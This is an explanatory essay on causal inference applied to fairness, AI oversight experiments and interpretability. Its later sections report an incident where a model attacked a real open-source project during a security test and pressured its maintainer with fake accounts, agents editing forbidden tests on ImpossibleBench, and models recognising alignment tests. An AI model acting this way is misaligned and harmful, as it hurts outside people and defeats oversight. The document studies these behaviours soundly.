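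Bhadane and colleagues also compare definitions of fairness based on the graph, on interventions and on counterfactuals. Some of these definitions are stricter than others, but they are all compatible with the same set of possible admissions data. The university's records therefore can't show that admissions meet a stricter definition rather than only a weaker one.

As in the coin-flip example, even a perfect experiment leaves some counterfactual questions open. Suppose an experiment shows that hard sessions succeed 60% of the time with review and 50% without. A customer whose hard session failed without review asks whether review would have saved it. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything else about the session, and consider two possible structural equations:

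- In the first, a session succeeds with review if U is below 0.6, and without review if U is below 0.5.
- In the second, a session succeeds with review if U is above 0.4, and without review if U is below 0.5.

Both equations give success rates of 60% with review and 50% without it, so no experiment on review can tell them apart. The customer's session failed without review, so its U was at least 0.5. Under the first equation, review would have saved the session only if U was below 0.6, which has a probability of 20%. Under the second, the probability is 100%, but review would also have caused 80% of the sessions that succeeded without it to fail. Other equations with the same success rates give every probability between 20% and 100%. If the company assumes that review never makes a session fail, the probability that review would have saved this one is 20%.

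### The range without assumptions

The data limit the answer to the customer's question to a range, not a single value. When the graph is in doubt, an analyst can also bound the effect of review by filling in the missing potential outcomes with the worst and best possible values. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

In the session table, 670 of the 1,000 reviewed sessions succeeded. Anywhere from 0 to 1,000 of the other 1,000 sessions, which were not reviewed, might have succeeded with review. If every session had been reviewed, the success rate would therefore have been between 670/2,000 = 33.5% and 1,670/2,000 = 83.5%. Of the unreviewed sessions, 820 succeeded, so if no session had been reviewed, the rate would have been between 820/2,000 = 41% and 1,820/2,000 = 91%.

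Lowest possible effect: 33.5% - 91% = -57.5 points

Highest possible effect: 83.5% - 41% = +42.5 points

The range includes the answers from both graphs, +7.5 and -15. For any outcome that either happens or does not, the range is 100 points wide, because the data contain exactly one of each session's two potential outcomes. It therefore always includes zero, and more logs of the same kind cannot narrow it.

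These bounds are useful mainly as a starting point, since they show how much of any narrower answer comes from assumptions. Suppose the company assumes only that the dispatcher did not send easier tasks to review, meaning that the unreviewed sessions would have succeeded at least as often as the reviewed ones if both groups had been reviewed or if neither had. Then the success rate would be at least 67% with review for everyone and at most 82% with no review. This raises the lowest possible effect to -15 points, giving a range of -15 to +42.5. People who disagree about the graph can still agree on this assumption, because it holds under both graphs.

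### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis falls between assuming no hidden confounding and allowing any amount. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst assumes a hidden confounder of a certain strength, recalculates the effect, and increases the strength until the effect disappears. An expert then judges whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

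The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, condenses this into one number. It starts from the risk ratio, RR, which is the larger of two rates divided by the smaller:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR - 1)).

Unreviewed sessions succeeded 82% of the time and reviewed ones 67%, so the risk ratio (RR) is 82/67 ≈ 1.22 and the E-value is about 1.75. A hidden confounder, such as how easy the task is, could explain the whole difference if easy tasks were about 1.75 times as common among unreviewed sessions as among reviewed ones and about 1.75 times as likely to succeed as other tasks. If both ratios are lower than that, the confounder can't explain the whole difference. One ratio can be lower if the other is higher. For example, if easy tasks are three times as common among unreviewed sessions, they need to be only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

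Suppose the first graph is correct but nobody recorded the hardness flag. Easy tasks make up 80% of the unreviewed sessions and 20% of the reviewed ones, a ratio of 4. Among unreviewed sessions, easy tasks succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 50%, a ratio of 1.8. Both ratios exceed 1.75, so hardness is strong enough to explain away the apparent harm. Adjusting for it even reverses the sign of the estimated effect.

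An E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so any study with these two rates would have an E-value of 1.75, whether the researchers had measured every important confounder or none. It therefore does not measure how likely a hidden confounder is. A confounder with both ratios at 1.75 could remove the effect in the worst case, but would not necessarily do so. The E-value also covers only confounding, so it does not account for bias from adjusting for a mediator or a collider.

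The E-value also depends on whether the analyst describes the outcome as success or failure. The same sessions failed 33% of the time with review and 18% without, which gives a risk ratio of 1.83 and an E-value of about 3.1. This makes the conclusion seem much more secure, but the hardness flag still explains away the association, because hard tasks are four times as common among reviewed sessions and at least five times as likely to fail. An E-value is informative only when compared with an estimate, on the same scale, of how strong the likely confounders are.

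A fairness auditor can likewise report results over a range of confounding strengths. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a finding that a model broke a fairness rule held for every strength from 0 to 1.5. A range is more useful than a single estimate, but the auditor still has to argue that real confounding is no stronger than 1.5.

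### Hidden confounding in counterfactual fairness

Kilbertus and colleagues calculate how unfair a counterfactually fair predictor could become if its causal model omits a confounder. Their main example is again the law school data, with race as the only protected attribute. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a causal model without hidden confounding, in which race affects earlier grades and the entrance test score, and grades also affect the test score. Train a predictor on each feature's unexplained remainder, as Kusner and colleagues did at Level 3.
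2. Fit a second model in which the remainders for grades and test score have a correlation p, as they would if something unrecorded affected both.
3. Use the second model to work out what each student's grades and test score would have been if the student's race were different.
4. Give these counterfactual features to the predictor, which still calculates remainders by the first model. The average squared change in its predictions is the counterfactual unfairness.

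The analyst sets a limit on the correlation and looks for the greatest unfairness within it. With two features, the worst case is at the limit, but with more, the analyst has to search for it by computer because some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, if two remainders are uncorrelated with each other, a third that is equally correlated with both can't have a correlation above about 0.71 with either.

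On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then changed little until the correlation approached 0.9, when it rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise comes from a small error in the form of the model and the second from numerical problems. They found a similar pattern when they predicted health from three measures of job satisfaction in a survey of UK National Health Service staff. In both cases, unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that ignored it.

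This supports the fair predictor less than it appears to. For the ordinary predictors, the researchers measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they would change with a person's race. The two quantities are not directly comparable.

Kilbertus and colleagues' method also covers a fairly harmless kind of confounding. In a linear version, race A affects grades G = αA + e and test score L = cA + bG + f, where the noise terms e and f have variance 1 and correlation p. An analyst who ignores the correlation estimates the effect of grades as b + p instead of b, and the direct effect of race as c - pα instead of c. If a student's race changed by one unit, grades would change by α, so the analyst's model implies that the test score would change by (c - pα) + (b + p)α = c + bα, which is correct because the two errors cancel. The remainders don't change with race,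 and the predictor stays fair however strong the confounding is. Unfairness can therefore arise in this method only from curved relationships, interactions or imperfect fitting.

The cancellation depends on race having no hidden common cause with the features. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, drop that condition and allow hidden confounding between the protected attribute and the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. They calculate upper and lower bounds on the direct effect of the attribute, its indirect effect through mediators, and the association that comes from common causes. A parameter Γ limits the strength of the hidden confounding. Γ equals 1 when there is none, and the bounds widen as Γ grows.

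Schröder and colleagues also use the bounds to train a predictor that minimizes error while keeping all three quantities below chosen limits, even in the worst case that Γ allows. The table shows results on simulated data with hidden confounding of the direct effect, averaged over five runs. A perfectly fair predictor would have zeros throughout.

| Predictor | Bounds on direct effect | Bounds on indirect effect |
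|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 0.06 to 0.14 | -0.25 to -0.14 |
| Fair if there is no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | -0.04 to -0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | -0.02 to -0.01 |

Most of the improvement in the indirect effect comes from having any fairness condition. Allowing for hidden confounding mainly reduces the direct effect, although the second predictor's direct effect varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.05).

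The researchers also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of inmates. An ordinary predictor predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while theirs predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true causal effects in these data, so the result shows what the method does but can't confirm that its predictions are fair. The guarantee also fails if the real confounding is stronger than the chosen Γ allows.

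### Bounding the effect of an untested model

Developers often update a model after a trial ends and can rarely afford a new trial for every version. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use trials of earlier models to bound the effect of deploying a new one. They run the new model on the cases from the old trial and check which of its predictions would have been correct. This is possible only if someone can establish the right answer for each case and the prediction does not change that answer. Medical diagnosis often meets both conditions.

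The method rests on four further assumptions:

- **Counterfactual correctness:** in any given case, a correct prediction leads to an outcome at least as good as an incorrect one would.
- **Trust:** people rely more on a model that is more accurate for that kind of case. The same correct prediction therefore does at least as much good coming from a more accurate model, and the same incorrect one at least as much harm.
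- **Neutral predictions:** some output, such as raising no alert, leaves people to act as they would without the model, however accurate it is.
- **Limits:** the outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

In a hypothetical example, a company has a new monitor that reads an AI agent's plan and alerts a human if it finds a harmful step. The company also has records of 100 sessions without a monitor, and experts have since established which plans contained a harmful step. The company runs the new monitor on these old plans.

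| Monitor's output | Sessions | Past success | Lowest success with monitor | Highest success with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 70 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct alert | 20 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| False alert | 10 | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| All sessions | 100 | 80% | 71% | 92% |

When the monitor raises no alert, the past success rate applies unchanged. Under the assumption of counterfactual correctness, a correct alert should leave the outcome no worse than before, because no alert was the wrong output, and a false alert should leave it no better, because no alert was the right output. Without this assumption, the success rate in the 30 sessions with alerts could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

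The central assumption can fail if, for example, physicians distrust a model so much that they do the opposite of what it recommends. A trial that randomly assigns people to one of two models can reveal such a failure. The analyst takes the cases in which the models disagreed and the first was correct, then compares average outcomes between the two groups. If outcomes were worse with the first model, by more than chance would explain, the assumption is false.

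Zhang and colleagues give similar tests for two of the other assumptions. If two models made the same correct prediction but outcomes were worse with the one that is more accurate for such cases, the assumption about trust is false. If both gave the neutral output and outcomes differed, the assumption about neutral predictions is false. These tests compare averages, so they can miss harm to some people when benefits to others offset it. A passing result also applies only to the models in the trial, and people may respond differently to the next one.

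Zhang and colleagues examined how narrow the bounds might be by simulating how judges and defendants would respond to various alert systems. The simulated defendants had the characteristics of those in a real trial in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail. The outcome runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a defendant appears in court, with a small penalty subtracted if bail was required. The last column gives the width of the range under an earlier method by Chen and Oberst that does not use correctness.

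| New alert system | Earlier data | Bounds | True value | Width | Earlier method's width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score, lower threshold | Trial with alerts | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.331 | 0.704 |
| New score | Trial with alerts | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.121 | 0.362 |
| High threshold | No alerts | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| Low threshold | No alerts | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.695 | 0.454 | 0.802 |

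Using correctness cut the width of the ranges by at least 43%, and every range contained the true value. The ranges are widest for systems that raise many untried alerts. In the first row, the alert system in the trial flagged 28% of defendants and the new one flagged 80%.

The simulation shows that the method works when people behave roughly as it assumes. It is not evidence that real judges behave this way, because the researchers programmed the simulated judges to respond more strongly to alerts from a more precise system. The researchers also treated it as known, for every defendant, whether that person would fail to appear if released without bail. In reality, this is known only for defendants whom judges released without bail. When the researchers hid the outcomes for the other defendants in the third case, the width of the range grew from 0.140 to 0.204, and the range still contained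 the true value.

If an AI agent sees a monitor's alert and revises its plan, the monitor has changed the right answer, and the bounds no longer apply to what follows. The company could avoid this by judging each plan as it stood before the alert.

The method can't show that the monitor helps if the company has only records without alerts. The success rate would be lowest if correct alerts didn't help and every session with a false alert failed, so the lower bound can never exceed the past rate. Data from a trial of an earlier, less accurate monitor could raise the bound above that rate. Suppose the earlier monitor had raised the same 20 correct alerts, and 90% of those sessions had succeeded. By the assumption about trust, at least 90% of them would also succeed with the new monitor. The lower bound would then rise from 71% to 81%, one point above the success rate without a monitor.

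## What a randomised experiment still assumes

The company with the disputed session records could avoid the argument over its hardness flag by tossing a coin before each new session and assigning a reviewer if it lands heads. The reviewed and unreviewed sessions would then differ at the start only by chance, and a confidence interval accounts for chance differences.

Random assignment justifies one assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability: on average, the two groups would have had the same results if both had got a review, or if neither had. A claim about the effect of review also needs several other assumptions that random assignment doesn't justify.

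### What the coin leaves open

Consistency means that the outcome of a reviewed session is the potential outcome the claim is about. If some reviewers read every command and others approve everything, the trial estimates the effect of that mixture of reviewers. A company that later hires only careful reviewers should expect a different result.

People may also not follow their random assignment. If reviewers miss a fifth of their sessions, comparing the groups as assigned still gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of assigning a reviewer. Dropping the missed sessions can bias the comparison, because reviewers may have missed them for a reason that also affects success, such as an outage.

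Positivity means that every kind of case had some chance of each assignment. If managers exempt urgent sessions from randomisation and always review them, the trial provides no evidence of how urgent sessions would go without review.

A randomised experiment still assumes no interference, meaning that one case's assignment does not affect another case's outcome. Suppose 70% of sessions would succeed if the company reviewed none. In a trial that reviews half of them, reviewers block commands that would have damaged shared files, which raises the success rate to 80% for reviewed sessions and 74% for the others. The difference between the groups is 6 points, although the reviewed sessions did 10 points better than they would have without any review. Interference can also exaggerate a benefit. For example, reviewers who handle half the sessions may be more careful than they would be if they handled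 all of them.

Even if all this holds, the estimate applies only to the cases in the trial. Applying it to other agents, tasks or years requires an argument that they resemble those cases in the features that make review work.

### A coin flip at every tool call

One coin flip per session can show whether reviewing whole sessions helps, but not which tool calls (the agent's requests to use software such as an order database) are worth reviewing. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead flip a coin at every tool call to decide whether a reviewer examines it before it runs. The agent continues either way. The design comes from mobile health research, where it is called a micro-randomized trial.

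The main test uses τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which a customer-support agent handles orders and accounts for simulated customers. The agents run on two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer is a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, which can approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The outcome is whether the task has succeeded by the end of the session.

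An early review can change which calls the agent proposes later and how many it makes. This doesn't confound the later comparisons, because each flip is random regardless of what happened before it. The researchers therefore don't need a causal graph of the agent or access to its internal state.

### Three effects of the same review

"The effect of reviewing this call" has no definite value until someone says what happens to the calls after it. Let h be everything on record when the agent proposes a call, Y the final outcome and π a rule for reviewing later calls. The effect is then

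b(h; π) = E[Y(review now, then π) - Y(no review now, then π) | h].

Sawarni and colleagues estimate three quantities:

- The effect of reviewing a call when a coin continues to decide every later review.
- The effect of reviewing a call when no later call gets a review.
- The gain from a whole policy, such as reviewing every order cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose an agent has misunderstood a customer and makes three calls. A reviewer who sees any one of them will notice the mistake and correct it for good, so the task succeeds if at least one call is reviewed and fails otherwise. The policy is to review all three.

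| Estimand | First call | Second call | Third call | Average or total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later reviews random | +25 points | +25 | +25 | +25 on average |
| No later reviews | +100 | +50 | +25 | +58 on average |
| Review every call, compared with none | | | | +100 in total |

When later reviews are random, reviewing the first call changes the outcome only if neither of the other two calls is reviewed, which happens a quarter of the time. With no later reviews, reviewing the first call always rescues the task. Reviewing the second call rescues it only in the half of sessions where the first call wasn't reviewed, because a coin flip still decides whether the first call is reviewed. A manager who took the +25 as the value of a review program would understate that value by a factor of four, and adding up the second row would give an impossible gain of 175 points.

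### What the design secures and what a model adds

To estimate the effect of a review when later reviews stay random, the analyst needs little more than the known coin-flip probabilities. The method predicts each outcome with and without review, then corrects the predictions using the observed outcomes. Suppose it predicts 50% success for reviewed calls of some kind, but the true rate is 80%. Outcomes among those reviewed calls will exceed the prediction by 30 points on average. Only half the calls were reviewed, so the method doubles each difference between outcome and prediction, and the correction averaged over all calls of that kind is 30 points. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

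The other two quantities concern rules that few sessions in the experiment happened to follow. In sessions with ten tool calls, for example, the coin leaves all ten unreviewed in one session out of 1,024 on average. Positivity holds because this probability is above zero, but an experiment with 2,280 such sessions would contain only about two with no calls reviewed.

Sawarni and colleagues fill the gap with a structural nested mean model. They assume that the effect of a review is a weighted sum of features they chose, such as the proposed tool, earlier errors and earlier reviews. They use the fitted effects to adjust each session's outcome for the reviews that the rule in question would have added or left out. Randomization helps estimate the weights but can't show that the effects have this form. If the effects take another form, the estimates can be biased and the confidence intervals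 can miss the true value more often than they should.

For the first estimand, the model's estimates were almost the same as those from the method that does not depend on it. This agreement is weak support for the model's other uses, because with a constant review probability of one half, the two methods should nearly agree on this quantity even if the model is only an approximation. Sawarni and colleagues also note that agreement under one rule for later reviews does not establish the model under another.

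They therefore ran a more demanding check on τ-bench Retail with GPT-5 nano. They chose nine policies, each of which reviews one kind of call, and estimated each policy's gain over never reviewing in two ways. They applied the model to the 2,280 randomized sessions they already had, and they measured the gain directly by running each policy in 456 new sessions, 4,104 in total. Both methods gave positive estimates for all nine policies, and eight of the nine direct estimates fell inside the model's 95% interval.

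This is good evidence that the model was not badly wrong for these policies. It could still be moderately wrong, because estimates can easily fall within wide intervals and all nine model estimates come from the same sessions. One miss doesn't show that the model is wrong, since the direct estimates are also noisy. The researchers report no such check for ToolSandbox, another benchmark where they rely on the same kind of model with different features.

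### One tool out of many

In the ToolSandbox benchmark, an agent completes tasks on a simulated phone, and the score measures how closely the agent's actions meet the requirements. Sawarni and colleagues estimated the effects of review for 49 overlapping groups of calls, from broad categories to single tools. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call in the time and calculations category raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval -0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that category, which builds a timestamp from a date and a time, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

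The timestamp tool's interval is weaker evidence for putting a reviewer there than it looks, because the intervals don't account for the number of groups. Even if review had no effect in any group, we would expect about two or three of 49 such intervals to exclude zero. A standard correction for 49 comparisons would widen the tool's interval to about -3 to +16, which includes zero. The original intervals for the tool and its category also overlap, so the data don't clearly show that the tool benefits more than its category. Sawarni and colleagues treat such results as candidates for a separate trial with the comparison fixed in advance, which seems right.

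The third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, illustrates another weakness of comparisons between groups. A coding agent can submit up to six solutions, and some of the tests contradict each other. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip determined whether the agent received a neutral note or a message urging it to edit the tests, which the rules forbid. The message raised the rate of rule violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth (interval 2.9 to 15.9).

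Each of these numbers is the effect of a randomized message, but which runs reached a fifth failure was not randomized. Runs in which the agent succeeded, reported the faulty tests or broke the rules had already ended, so the later group is a different set of runs. An early message can also make less difference, because later messages may provoke a violation regardless of the early one. The gap between 3.3 and 9.4 is therefore not the effect of having fewer attempts left.

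A company with a stronger agent than those tested has to make its own argument that the results carry over. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that they tested relatively small models on benchmarks that frontier models may have saturated. A better agent might make fewer errors for a reviewer to correct, or it might make errors that the reviewer can't spot. The reviewer in these experiments was also a model with no other work waiting, so a company planning to use human reviewers would be testing a different intervention.

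### Two trials of AI coding tools

Human subjects can decline to take part in an experiment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in the second of two trials on how AI tools affect the speed of experienced open-source developers. In both trials, the developers listed tasks from their own projects, each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and the developers recorded how long it took.

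The first trial used data from February to June 2025. The second began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 returning | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | -4% | -15% to +9% |

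The change from 19% slower to 18% faster may not be due to better tools, because random assignment applied only within each trial and the comparison between them is observational. Between the trials, METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, some of the original developers did not return, and those who did may have submitted different tasks. METR believes, largely from conversations with participants, that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but describes its data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

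More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish the ones they were assigned to do without AI, and one developer finished none of these.

Withholding a task and abandoning one have different consequences. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 2 hours with or without AI, while the other half take 10 hours without it and 5 with it. Across all tasks, AI cuts the average time from 6 hours to 3.5.

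If the developer withholds the long tasks, the trial contains only two-hour tasks and shows no effect. This result is correct for those tasks but wrong for the developer's work as a whole. If the developer instead submits everything and abandons the long tasks whenever AI is not allowed, the finished tasks average 2 hours without AI and 3.5 with it. AI then appears to make tasks take 75% longer, although it slows down none of them. Withholding tasks before random assignment limits which tasks the result describes, while abandoning them afterward can undo the balance that the assignment created.

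Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take would remove much of the error in this example, but it would not help if they abandoned tasks that turned out harder than expected.

### Is the later estimate a lower bound?

METR concludes that its later estimate is likely a lower bound on the true speedup for these developers. Considering only the withheld tasks, this is correct if AI would save a larger share of the time on them than on the submitted ones. That condition is easy to meet for the new developers, whose submitted tasks show a saving of only 4%. If a fifth of their tasks were missing and AI would have halved the time for those, the average saving would be (0.8 × 4%) + (0.2 × 50%), or about 13%. For the returning developers, AI would have to save more than 18% on the missing tasks.

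One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If those estimates are accurate, such tasks easily exceed either threshold. But developers withhold tasks because of the savings they expect, and METR warns that its first trial showed developers' estimates of speedup to be quite unreliable. If expected savings were unrelated to actual savings, the withheld tasks would on average save as much time as the submitted ones, and withholding them would cause no bias.

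An outside reanalysis of METR's public data offers a partial test, because developers had forecast each task's length with and without AI before the random assignment. The speedup was about 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This suggests that expectations carry some information, as METR's argument requires. The evidence is weak, though, because the analyst tried several ways of dividing the tasks, favored a cutoff that produced a larger difference, and reported no confidence intervals. The one-hour cutoff also tends to select long tasks, so the difference may partly reflect task length.

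The same reanalysis estimates a speedup of 20% after allowing for selection. This assumes that half of all tasks and developers are missing, and that the missing developers benefit about as much as the one with the largest estimated speedup, 25%. METR's survey figure was the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks missing, and METR thinks selection affects only a minority of tasks and a minority of developers. The analyst acknowledges that the scenario is deliberately generous. It also can't correct for tasks that nobody observed.

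Besides selection, the trial has other problems, some of which could bias the estimate upward. Developers reported that the quality of finished work differed between the conditions. If they wrote fewer tests or less documentation when they used AI, part of the time saved came from leaving work undone. One developer also compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. For someone in that position, the trial measures the slowdown from losing AI after adapting to it, which may be larger than the speedup from adopting it.

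Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an AI agent was running, which made their time records hard to interpret. Working this way may also violate the assumption of no interference, because the time that AI frees on one task can change how the developer works on another, including one assigned to be done without AI. METR judged these other problems less severe than selection, but the bound still depends on them not outweighing selection. Both confidence intervals also include slowdowns of up to 9%.

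METR is considering several new designs, and each relies less on one assumption but more on another. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the tasks might be less like their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would make them less selective about which tasks they submit, but more developers would probably refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay might keep more developers in the study. None of these designs would make a result for 2025's tools apply to later ones.

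### Telling a model that its target is real

An experimenter testing an AI model doesn't have to recruit participants and can rerun the same situation as often as needed. But the experimenter usually controls what the model reads, while the claim being tested may be about what the model believes.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. This was the most severe case, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos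 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. Perhaps this false belief caused the attack, and correcting it would have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet access.

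On long tasks, a model's history is periodically replaced by a summary that the model writes. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added 0 to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification and recorded whether the model continued the attack, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer.

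About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to say, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the clarifications did not change its behaviour. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%.

The researchers chose which clarifications to add, so comparing the runs gives the effect of telling the model that its target is real. The effect of the model believing this is a different estimand. If telling the model affects its attacks only by changing that belief, the effect of telling is roughly the share of runs in which it changes the belief that guides the model's actions, multiplied by the effect of that belief on attacking. The product is zero if either factor is zero, and the attack rate alone can't show which factor is responsible.

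At least three explanations fit. The clarifications may have changed how Mythos 5 answered questions but not what it assumed while working. Its working assumption may have changed, but the attack may not have depended on it. Or the plan to attack may have led the model to conclude that its target was simulated, rather than the reverse, in which case correcting the conclusion would leave the plan in place.

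Järviniemi and colleagues favor the third explanation and call it "motivated reasoning." They compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project in 90% of its answers, although many human developers keep such a file. In the runs with 16 clarifications, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, and Mythos 5 answered "simulated" more often as the task went on.

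That drift also supports the first explanation, since it suggests that the clarifications lost their effect while the model was working. The one-sided errors could also have a more innocent cause, because a model that had learned in training to expect invented people in security exercises would err mostly in the same direction. That expectation alone doesn't explain why the error became more common during the task, so motivated reasoning remains plausible. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their evidence about its origins in training as relatively indirect.

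Another version of the experiment shows that Mythos 5 did not ignore the summary. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. What the model is told can therefore change its behavior a great deal. But the added section was an instruction, which a model can follow without changing its belief about who the target is.

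The measure of belief is also uncertain, because the apparent conflict between belief and action depends partly on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they had said that an attack would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, there was clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions for three models.

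It is also hard to know how far the replay's results carry over to real systems. The maintainer in the replay really was simulated, so the clarifications were false there. A model that noticed this might attack because it knew nobody would be hurt, while one that suspected a test of its conduct might hold back. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers didn't vary this suspicion independently of the model, so they can't tell whether the newer models are safer or better at recognizing tests.

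Adding more clarifications would not separate the effect of telling the model something from the effect of the model believing it, because each clarification is also text the model reads. To measure the effect of the belief, an experimenter has to change the belief while keeping the text the same, which means intervening inside the model.

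## Interventions on a model's internal activations

Intervening inside a model means editing its activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. A language model computes them layer by layer, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word.

Few systems are as well suited to causal inference as a neural network. The experimenter can set any activation to any value. Editing an activation doesn't change the weights, which determine how each layer responds to the one before, so the autonomy condition holds exactly for individual activations. Every common cause of an activation and the output is in the prompt or an earlier layer, where the experimenter can record it.

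An experimenter can see both potential outcomes of a single case by running the same prompt with and without the edit. If the model samples each word at random, both runs have to use the same random numbers. The customer who asked whether review would have saved one failed session could get only a range, because different structural equations fit the same experimental results. For a language model, the experimenter can read the structural equation, which is the program that turns random numbers into words.

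The remaining assumptions mostly concern what the activations mean. People want to know about refusal, honesty or the belief that a target is simulated, but the network's code doesn't show which activations correspond to them. Different ways of changing a belief may have different effects, as with total cholesterol. An edit may also put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, where its behavior may have little to do with how it normally works. Results from one set of prompts may not hold for another.

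### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component, such as a neuron or a group of neurons. The experimenter runs the model on a set of prompts and records a result, such as the share it refuses. They then run the same prompts with the component's activations set to zero or to their average value, and compare the two results.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves a component's activations. They then run the model on a second prompt, replace the component's activations with the saved ones, and check whether the output moves toward the answer to the first prompt.

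Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction. A common way to find the direction is to average a layer's activations over prompts that involve a concept and subtract the average over prompts that don't, which gives a vector v. While the model answers a new prompt, the experimenter adds αv to the layer's activations, and repeats this with different values of α to see how the behavior changes. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

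Ablation and patching can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Suppose two components, A and B, are both active when a request is harmful and inactive when it is harmless.

| Rule the model follows | Ablate A on a harmful request | Patch A into a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if A or B is active | Still refuses | Refuses |
| Refuse only if both are active | Complies | Complies |

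Under the first rule, A is sufficient for refusal but not necessary, so an experimenter who only ablated it would conclude that it plays no part. Patching alone would miss A under the second rule, because there it is necessary but not sufficient. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often claim to have found *the* mechanism for a behavior after a successful patch. That claim also requires showing that the component is necessary and that no other component could have the same effect.

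### Refusal at three levels

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show how Pearl's three levels apply inside a model. At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict refusal from one layer's activations. If the probe does better than chance, that layer contains information about refusal, but it doesn't necessarily compute refusal. An earlier layer may have detected something else, such as a mention of weapons, that affects both these activations and the decision to refuse. In that case, editing the activations the probe uses might not change whether the model refuses.

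In an intervention, the researcher sets a layer's activations to a chosen value and compares the model's refusal rate with its usual rate. A difference shows that editing this layer changes how often the model refuses under the test conditions. It doesn't show that the layer is the only place where an edit would work, or that the edit would stop a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals).

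The counterfactual question is which edit would have made the model refuse a specific prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. If the researcher reruns that prompt with an edit and the model refuses, the edit would have prevented that harmful answer. To say anything about other prompts, the researcher needs a structural model that explains why the edit worked.

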